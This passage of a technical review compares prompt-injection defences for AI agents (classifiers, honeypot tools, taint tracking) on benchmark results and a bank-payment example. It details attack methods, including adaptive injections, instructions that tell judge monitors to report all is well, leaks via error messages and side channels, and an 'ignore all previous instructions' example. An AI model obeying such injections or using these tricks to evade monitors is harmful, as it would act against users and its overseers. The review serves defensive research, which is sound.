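Li and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, and some of their results for competing systems look odd. On AgentDojo, attacks against CaMeL succeeded in 28.1% of cases with DeepSeek and 36.1% with GPT-5.6 Luna, although CaMeL's developers reported no successful attacks. Attacks against the undefended DeepSeek agent succeeded 99.8% of the time, while *APEX* measured 17.0% for the same model. The 99.8% covers only the most successful group of attacks, which may explain part of that gap.

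The results for FIDES on WASP are harder to believe. With Qwen, attacks succeeded 40.5% of the time with FIDES and 19.0% of the time with no defence, and the agent completed no tasks with FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop FIDES, say that it performs much like PRUDENTIA on WASP, which would mean almost no successful attacks, but they used different models and didn't publish separate figures for FIDES. FIDES was probably connected incorrectly in the Qwen test, because a defence shouldn't double the attack success rate, but a third team would need to run it to be sure.

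### Why defences fail

Ji and colleagues examined the attacks that got past nine defences and traced them to six causes. Two concern models that make mistakes, either when judging whether something is an attack or when fine-tuning doesn't carry over to new attacks. The other four can affect a taint-tracking system as well:

- The defence controls too loosely which tools the agent may choose.
- It controls too loosely which arguments the agent may pass to them.
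- It lets some untrusted text reach a component that should never see it.
- Its policies don't cover every dangerous action.

The bank's P1* policy is an example of the second problem because it checks who decided to make a payment but not where the account number came from. CaMeL's 7.2% on Agent Security Bench, where the attacker's tools look like ones the user might want, may be an example of the first.

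They then designed attacks to exploit these causes. One attack disguises the attacker's request as part of the user's task, which raised attack success up to fourfold against particular defences. Another targets incomplete isolation and exposed a previously unknown vulnerability in one system. Such a flaw lies in the code around the labels, so a proof about the labels would not have revealed it.

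### The objection that the attacks were fixed

Most of the figures in this section come from tests against attacks that predate the defence. Narisetty and colleagues argue that confidence in taint tracking and similar systems is premature, because text-based defences also did very well against fixed attacks until adaptive attackers broke most of them.

Comparing taint tracking with text-based detection on a fixed set of injections is only partly fair, because such a set tests very little of what an adaptive attacker would try against taint tracking. Rewording an injection can fool a classifier but not a label check, which doesn't depend on the wording. The attacker would have to use other methods, such as getting text mislabelled, persuading a user to endorse it, exploiting a side channel or reaching the goal through actions the policy allows.

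In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested one such weak point in Progent. Progent enforces rules about which tools an agent may call and with which arguments, but it doesn't track where the arguments came from. Ordinary code applies the rules, while a language model writes and updates them as tool results arrive. The adaptive attack described the malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorised, to try to make the model add it to the rules.

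| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent remained effective against the adaptive attack, but the test covered only eight user tasks in each application. The fall from 10.8% to 4.2% in Slack is therefore a difference of about three attacks out of 40. In banking, the adaptive attack succeeded slightly more often than the standard one, by about one attack in 72. All three runs used the same cases, so their close agreement doesn't show that other cases would give similar results.

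The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a weak model that followed none of the injections in the office suite even without a defence. The only adaptive attack was one handwritten template. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its politer wording also made the agent less likely to follow it. If so, the 2.6% is partly due to a poor attack. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this approach. No one has peer-reviewed the study.

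With Progent, agents also completed fewer tasks under attack (27.1%, down from 45.2%) and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

The test therefore offers some support for enforcing rules outside the model, but it doesn't show how well taint labels would work. Narisetty and colleagues also leave open whether an attack using only authorised actions would succeed.

### Gaps that remain by design

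A taint-tracking system can work exactly as intended and still let an attack through.

Every guarantee depends on labels that someone has to assign. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed specifies how to do this in enough detail, down to which header, stretch of text or upstream agent to trust. Coarse labels can make tasks fail even without an attack. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks for a password reset link, and the mailbox contains one message from the company's own domain and another from an AOL account. FIDES treated the body of every e-mail as untrusted, so both messages had the same label and the agent failed to return the right link. Labels based on a verified sender would solve that problem, but they wouldn't protect against an attacker who took over the sender's account.

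Users can also introduce hostile text by pasting a stranger's e-mail into the chat. FIDES and CaMeL would treat the user's whole message as trusted, and PACE would have the same problem because it derives its permissions from the user's request. The interface could label pasted text separately, but the system would need a way to determine whether the user wants the instructions in it followed.

Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks that depend on untrusted content to be the deepest unsolved problem. When an agent adds an e-mailed meeting request to the calendar, a label can mark the time and participant list as coming from a stranger, but the user asked the agent to use those details.

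Costa and colleagues give an example in which the agent books a hotel if its rating is above 4. An isolated model reads the reviews and returns true or false. Anyone who can post a review can try to change that answer, and if the policy accepts untrusted yes-or-no answers, the booking goes through. As with the forged invoice, the attacker only has to put a false value where the user told the agent to look, and doesn't need a hidden command.

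Other attacks never reach a sensitive tool call. An e-mail could instruct the isolated model to leave a complaint out of a summary or to return an empty one. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such attacks. The warning that Costa and colleagues suggest would appear beside almost every summary of somebody else's e-mail, so users would soon learn to ignore it.

Side channels reveal information through an agent's behaviour. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working ones against their own system, one of which uses errors that the attacker triggers. For example, a program might stop with an error if a secret balance is above €1,000 and otherwise load a page from the attacker's website. The attacker could then infer something about the balance from whether the request arrives. Li and colleagues acknowledge that refusals can leak information in the same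 way in PACE. Closing these channels would mean hiding whether a program had failed or been blocked, which would make it harder for honest users to find out what went wrong.

The remedy for many of these problems is to ask the user. That works only if people read what they approve, and they tend to stop reading when requests are frequent. If one task in 1,000 contained an attack, a user would see about 94 harmless requests for each attack at PRUDENTIA's rate with GPT-5, and about 740 with an agent that always asks. Kolluri and colleagues also warn that an attacker may be able to influence the text on the approval screen. For the €900 transfer, that text could include the stranger's explanation of why the payment is due.

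## Comparing the three methods on the same attacks

The best classifier in Liu's AgentDojo test caught 82% of attacks, AgentShield caught 91% of successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini, and FIDES stopped 100% of the attacks that violated its policy. These figures can't be used to rank the methods because they count different things. Liu's figure is the share of poisoned texts caught, whether or not an agent would have followed them. AgentShield's figure excludes injections the model ignored. FIDES's figure doesn't reflect the drop in completed tasks, since GPT-4o completed 34 fewer in every 100 with FIDES.

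An operator needs two other numbers: the percentage of attack attempts that end in harm and the percentage of harmless tasks that the defence disrupts.

### Harm per 100 attempts

We can't work out harm from a detector's score on individual texts, because the number of successful attacks also depends on which injections the detector misses. Suppose an undefended agent obeys 16 of 100 injections and a detector misses 18 of the 100. If the detector's misses are unrelated to which injections the agent obeys, about 3 attacks succeed. If the agent obeys only injections that the detector misses, all 16 succeed. The detector's score is 82% in both cases. Disturbance is easier to work out because Liu also counted blocked tasks, and the best classifier blocked none of AgentDojo's 97 tasks.

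AgentShield's results can be converted to successful attacks per 100 attempts if we assume that every alarm comes in time to prevent the harm. On GPT-4o-mini, Rassul and Rashid counted 129 successful attacks in 512 runs. AgentShield caught 117 of them, which leaves 12, or 2.3 per 100 attempts. They also report a 10.0% success rate without AgentShield, and the same detection rate would reduce that to 0.9 per 100. Most of the reduction comes from the allowlist, since decoys alone would have left at least 22 of the original 25 per 100. No harmless run raised an alarm, but the study doesn't report whether the extra tools made the agent fail more tasks.

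Ji and colleagues compared several defences more directly, running them against the same AgentDojo attacks with GPT-4o. One defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a neutral prompt in place of the user's request. If the agent makes similar tool calls in both runs, something in the data probably caused them, and MELON raises an alarm.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed, per 100 | Harmless tasks completed, per 100 | False alarms, per 100 harmless tasks | Tokens | Time |
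|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 80.4 | None possible | 1× | 1× |
| LlamaFirewall's judge | 1.7 | 77.3 | About 4 | 2.0× | 2.8× |
| CaMeL, automatic parts only | 1.2 | 59.8 | Not reported | 0.6× | 3.5× |
| MELON | 0.2 | 72.1 | About 8 | 6.7× | 2.8× |

The false alarm figures are averages of the rates for the four applications, weighted by their number of tasks.

The judge seems to offer the best trade-off, since it removes nearly nine tenths of the harm and the agent completes only about three fewer tasks in 100. But on Agent Security Bench, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against the judge, compared with 7.2% for CaMeL and 4.1% for MELON. The judge also has more information than a filter on incoming text, because its input includes the agent's actions. The CaMeL row is weak evidence about taint tracking, because the test was probably run without the policies that check labels.

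The comparison includes no honeypot tools. The closest match is from *APEX*, which tested AgentShield on the same benchmark with a different model, where about 0.5 attacks per 100 still succeeded.

### AgentShield's own baselines

Rassul and Rashid compared AgentShield with two classifiers, using 284 attack prompts and 177 harmless ones.

| Classifier | Attacks flagged: English | Kurdish | Arabic | Harmless prompts flagged: English | Kurdish | Arabic |
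|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 44.6% | 97.6% | 74.4% | 2.1% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ProtectAI's classifier flagged attacks and harmless prompts at almost exactly the same rate in both Kurdish and Arabic, so its alarms in those languages did not help tell the two apart. Its detection rate was highest in Kurdish, but an operator with Kurdish-speaking customers would have to switch it off because it also flagged so many harmless prompts.

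Prompt Guard 2 caught about three of Rassul and Rashid's 284 attacks. In Liu's test, its larger version caught 69.4% of AgentDojo's attacks. Differences between the attacks probably explain much of the gap. AgentDojo's standard injection is labeled as an important message, while many of Rassul and Rashid's prompts just give the action the agent should take, such as transferring $500. Liu also adjusted the alarm threshold.

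This is the closest to a direct comparison between text detectors and honeypot tools, but it isn't fair, because the classifiers scored prompts in isolation while AgentShield monitored agents that had read them. When measured the same way as the classifiers, by the share of all attempts that raise an alarm, AgentShield scored 45.3% in English on GPT-4o-mini, about the same as ProtectAI's 44.6%. The study also reports no false positives for AgentShield in Kurdish or Arabic, but the only harmless runs it describes are AgentDojo's standard tasks, which are in English. A fair test would use each classifier to screen the input to the same agents and count the harmful actions that still occur.

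*INFUSE* reports that safety classifiers designed for chat transferred poorly to injections placed in an agent's environment, which is another reason not to assume that scores on prompts will hold for agents.

The other baseline, spotlighting, did run inside the agents. It wraps tool results in delimiters and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. With spotlighting, the attack success rate rose from 10.0% to 13.3% on GPT-4o-mini, stayed at 7.2% on DeepSeek-V3 and fell from 1.8% to 0.2% on Llama 3.3. No attack succeeded on GPT-5-mini with or without it. The rise on GPT-4o-mini is about 17 more successful attacks in 512 runs. If spotlighting had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance roughly one time in ten. These results are a good reason not to rely on spotlighting, but they don't establish that it makes agents less safe.

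Rassul and Rashid also combined spotlighting with AgentShield in 160 runs and detected 71.9% of attacks, compared with 0% for spotlighting alone. Spotlighting never raises alarms, so its detection rate could only be 0%. To find out what the combination adds, they would have needed to run AgentShield alone on the same attacks.

### Classifiers and taint tracking on one benchmark

At least two studies have run text classifiers and taint-based systems on the same cases. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, tested ten defences on 60 open-ended tasks and 560 attacks involving shopping, GitHub and everyday errands. These are their results with GPT-4o:

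| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 53.3% | 55.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 27.2% | 60.0% | 20.8% |
| PIGuard | 1.7% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL and ProtectAI's classifier are almost equally useless on AgentDyn, for different reasons. CaMeL can't change its plan, but every AgentDyn task requires the agent to do so after reading something, compared with only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Every AgentDyn task also includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as "log in first" on a checkout page, and a classifier that treats every instruction as an attack will remove it. Prompt Guard 2 leaves harmless text alone, but when it detects an injection, it discards the whole tool result, including any information the agent needed.

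AgentDyn shares several authors with PIGuard, which makes PIGuard's poor result easier to believe. However, AgentDyn instructed every agent to finish its tasks without asking the user for confirmation. This rules out the usual remedy for over-tainting, so taint tracking might do much better if users could approve actions.

The PACE study by Li and colleagues repeated part of this test with three 2026 models. With PIGuard, agents again completed only 4% to 7% of tasks. With Prompt Guard 2, they completed 58% to 69%, but 23.5% to 33.0% of attacks in the worst group succeeded, slightly more than with no defence.

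The same study includes a conventional taint tracker, which it calls DTA, for comparison on AgentDojo. DTA let fewer attacks through than DataSentinel, a text detector, for all three types of attack on all three models, but agents using it completed far fewer tasks. With Qwen-3.8-27B, 1.0% of attacks using the important-message template succeeded against DTA and 35.3% against DataSentinel. Agents completed 29.8% of tasks with DTA and 73.8% with DataSentinel. The two designs would be expected to differ in this way, but the exact figures deserve little trust. In the same test, AgentDojo's own injection detector appeared to raise attack success from 30.2% to 96.0%. Removing suspicious text shouldn't triple the number of successful attacks, so the detector was probably connected incorrectly.

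### Five versions of the bank attack

No benchmark tests all three methods on attacks chosen to show how they differ, so the results in the table below are inferred from the methods' designs, not measured. In the assumed scenario, the customer has asked the agent to review the month's transactions and pay an invoice. The agent's tool list includes the decoy `export_all_user_data`. The taint-tracking policy allows a payment only if the customer's request led to it and the recipient is someone the customer named or has already saved.

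| Attack | Text-based detector | Honeypot tool | Taint tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions and send €900 | Detects it, because the wording is typical of attacks | Misses it, because the agent uses `send_money` | Blocks it, because the account number came from a stranger |
| A polite note asks for €900 "as agreed" | Probably misses it, because honest notes look the same | Misses it, for the same reason as above | Blocks it, because the label doesn't depend on the wording |
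| A description asks for an export of all customer records | Often detects it, because requests for bulk data are common in attacks | Detects it if the agent picks the decoy | Blocks any real tool that would send the data out |
| A saved supplier's invoice asks for €900 when the customer owes €90 | Misses it, because only a number is wrong | Misses it, because paying the invoice is the task | Misses it, unless the policy also bars untrusted amounts, which would block honest invoices |
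| A description makes the agent leave a payment out of its review | May detect an instruction, but misses a false statement | Misses it, because there is no harmful tool call | Misses it, unless the interface marks the answer as untrusted |

Some measured results support these entries. Munirathinam's patterns caught far more explicit overrides than subtle injections. Ji and colleagues describe a case of false values in a document the customer trusts. A user asked CaMeL to adjust a rent payment according to a notice from the landlord, and an injection in the notice supplied a different account number. CaMeL scheduled the payment to the attacker, even though its plan was exactly what the user wanted. With its policies on, CaMeL could have rejected the account number, but no label would reveal a wrong amount in an honest landlord's notice.

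The export row makes the honeypot look better than it is. None of the bank agent's four real tools exports records, so the request could have done little damage even without the decoy. The alarm is still useful because it shows the bank that the agent follows instructions from strangers and that one of the thirty descriptions may be poisoned.

An attacker can also rewrite an attack so that it falls in a different row of the table. Ji and colleagues used a language model to rewrite injections so that they needed only tools the user's task was likely to use. For example, an order to e-mail the user's unread messages to a stranger became an order to save them in a file and share the file. That version would avoid a decoy tool, and it looks more like ordinary work to a judge. The attack success rate rose from 0.84% to 3.37% against LlamaFirewall and from 0.95% to 1.90% against CaMeL. Part of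 these increases may come from a change in scoring, since a language model scored the rewritten attacks while ordinary code scored the originals.

### Timing, set-up and what an alarm reveals

A text detector runs before the agent reads the content, so it is the only one of the three methods that can keep a misleading sentence out of the agent's answer. Honeypot tools and taint tracking act only when the agent calls a tool. Taint tracking stops that call, whereas a honeypot tool may raise an alarm only after the agent has misused a real tool.

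Small classifiers and decoys need very little computation. A judge model roughly doubled token use in Ji and colleagues' test. CaMeL used fewer tokens than the undefended agent in the same test, perhaps partly because it ended some tasks early without completing them. Its developers, however, reported 2.8 times as many input tokens as for an undefended agent when they used a different model. MELON's second run should double the computation, but token use rose 6.7-fold.

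Setting up a text detector means installing it and choosing a threshold. Honeypot tools need suitable names and a trial on ordinary traffic. Taint tracking takes the most work, because someone has to label each source and write a policy for each sensitive tool.

Taint tracking takes effort, but it produces a more useful record. If it blocks the €900 transfer, the investigator can see that the account number came from a particular transaction description. This doesn't prove an attack, because an honest invoice from a new supplier would trigger the same block. A text detector identifies the suspicious text but doesn't show whether the agent would have obeyed it. A decoy alarm is strong evidence that the agent did something wrong, but it doesn't show which text caused it.

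MELON's alarm adds a different kind of evidence because it shows that the agent makes the call even when the user hasn't asked for it. In the banking example, an agent told only to summarise its data would still try to send the stranger €900. MELON would probably miss the inflated invoice, since an agent given the neutral prompt would have no reason to pay it.

MELON's false alarm rate is high for a system that interrupts work. Rassul and Rashid cite 9.28%, close to the roughly 8% in Ji and colleagues' test. MELON's protection may also vary with the model. In the PACE study, 43% to 61% of attacks succeeded against MELON with GPT-5.6 Luna, though the doubts about that study's other baselines also apply to this result.

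### Combining the checks

*PrISM* (Anderson, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, combines taint tracking with a text detector. PrISM is a proxy, software that sits between an agent and its MCP tool servers. It applies a strict integrity policy to the data that passes through it, and it uses PromptArmor, the judge-based detector, to look for malicious instructions in tool descriptions.

The division makes sense because many label-based systems overlook tool descriptions. The agent reads them before calling any tool, and defences often treat them as trusted, so a poisoned description could steer the agent without receiving an untrusted label. Descriptions also rarely change, so an operator can scan each one when connecting a server and have a person review any alarm. A false positive then takes a few minutes to review instead of blocking a customer's payment.

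GPT-5.4-mini detected poisoned descriptions with an AUC of 0.985, meaning that a randomly chosen poisoned description would score higher than a randomly chosen clean one 98.5% of the time. The AUC doesn't measure the false alarm rate at any particular threshold.

*PrISM* reduced the worst-case attack success rate on InjecAgent from 67.75% to 0.13%, "at the expense of autonomous utility". InjecAgent is poorly suited to measuring that loss of utility, because its cases last only one step and the PACE study lists no utility score for it. A strict label check is most likely to block legitimate work when an agent reads several sources before acting, which InjecAgent hardly tests.

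For the bank, a fuller version of this design could work in the following order:

1. When the operator connects a tool server, a judge model scans the tool descriptions.
2. When a tool returns data, the software labels each field by its origin, and a text detector looks for injections.
3. Before each tool call, the monitor compares the tool's name with the list of decoys.
4. It then checks the labels of the arguments against the policy.
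5. If the only problem is an unfamiliar recipient, it shows the customer the name and amount and asks for approval.

The text detector in step 2 offers some protection against misleading summaries, which the later steps don't cover. But a clean result must never raise the label to trusted, because an attacker who evades the detector would then also get past step 4. The decoy check can expose a hijacked agent even if the operator forgot to write a policy for a tool. The label check stops the polite transfer, which the other two methods are likely to miss.

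FIDES and CaMeL are designed to keep untrusted text from the planner, so an injection should never lead it to call a decoy. A decoy call would suggest that the isolation had failed. Ji and colleagues found such a failure in CaMeL. The user asked for a restaurant booking based on ratings, and CaMeL's program tried to convert a review into a number. The conversion failed, and the error message quoted the review, including a hidden instruction to book a particular hotel. CaMeL passed the message to its planning model to fix the program, and the model added the hotel booking. A decoy wouldn't have caught that attack, because the hotel booking used a real tool, but it might catch another attack that reached the planner the same way.

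### Failures that occur together

Two different methods can miss the same attack, just as two text detectors can. An attacker can avoid both text detectors and decoys by writing in an ordinary tone and asking for an ordinary payment. If the attacker knows the defences, this bank can rely only on the label check, no matter how many detectors run before it.

Defences that use language models can also share a weakness, because those models can themselves be misled. LlamaFirewall's judge approved a malicious call to create an account during a task about comparing investments, reasoning that the agent might need the account to get data. Ji and colleagues then wrote injections with separate instructions for each model, telling a judge to report that all was well and the agent to carry out the attack. The attack success rate rose from 0.95% to 4.53% against MELON, and from 2.07% to 5.37% against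 Task Shield, another defence that relies on judge models. Adding a second judge to check the first would give the attacker one more model to target. Injected instructions can't persuade a label check written in ordinary code, because the check doesn't use a model to interpret the text.

False alarms also add up when detectors are combined. LlamaFirewall's judge flagged roughly 4% of harmless tasks and MELON roughly 8%. Stopping a run whenever either raised an alarm would interrupt about 12% of harmless tasks if the alarms were independent, and about 8% if MELON also flagged every task the judge flagged. Some overlap seems likely, since each flagged 15% of harmless tasks in the Slack suite and none in the travel suite.

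Stopping a run only when both raise an alarm would cut the disturbance to between 0.3% and 4%, but an attacker would then need to evade only one of them. It might be better to reserve the check that takes more computation for actions the labels already mark as risky. For example, the bank could run MELON's comparison only when the agent is about to pay an account number that came from outside. Ordinary reviews would then need no extra computation, and the customer would see fewer approval requests. A payment that passed the comparison would still need approval, because a forged invoice passes it too.
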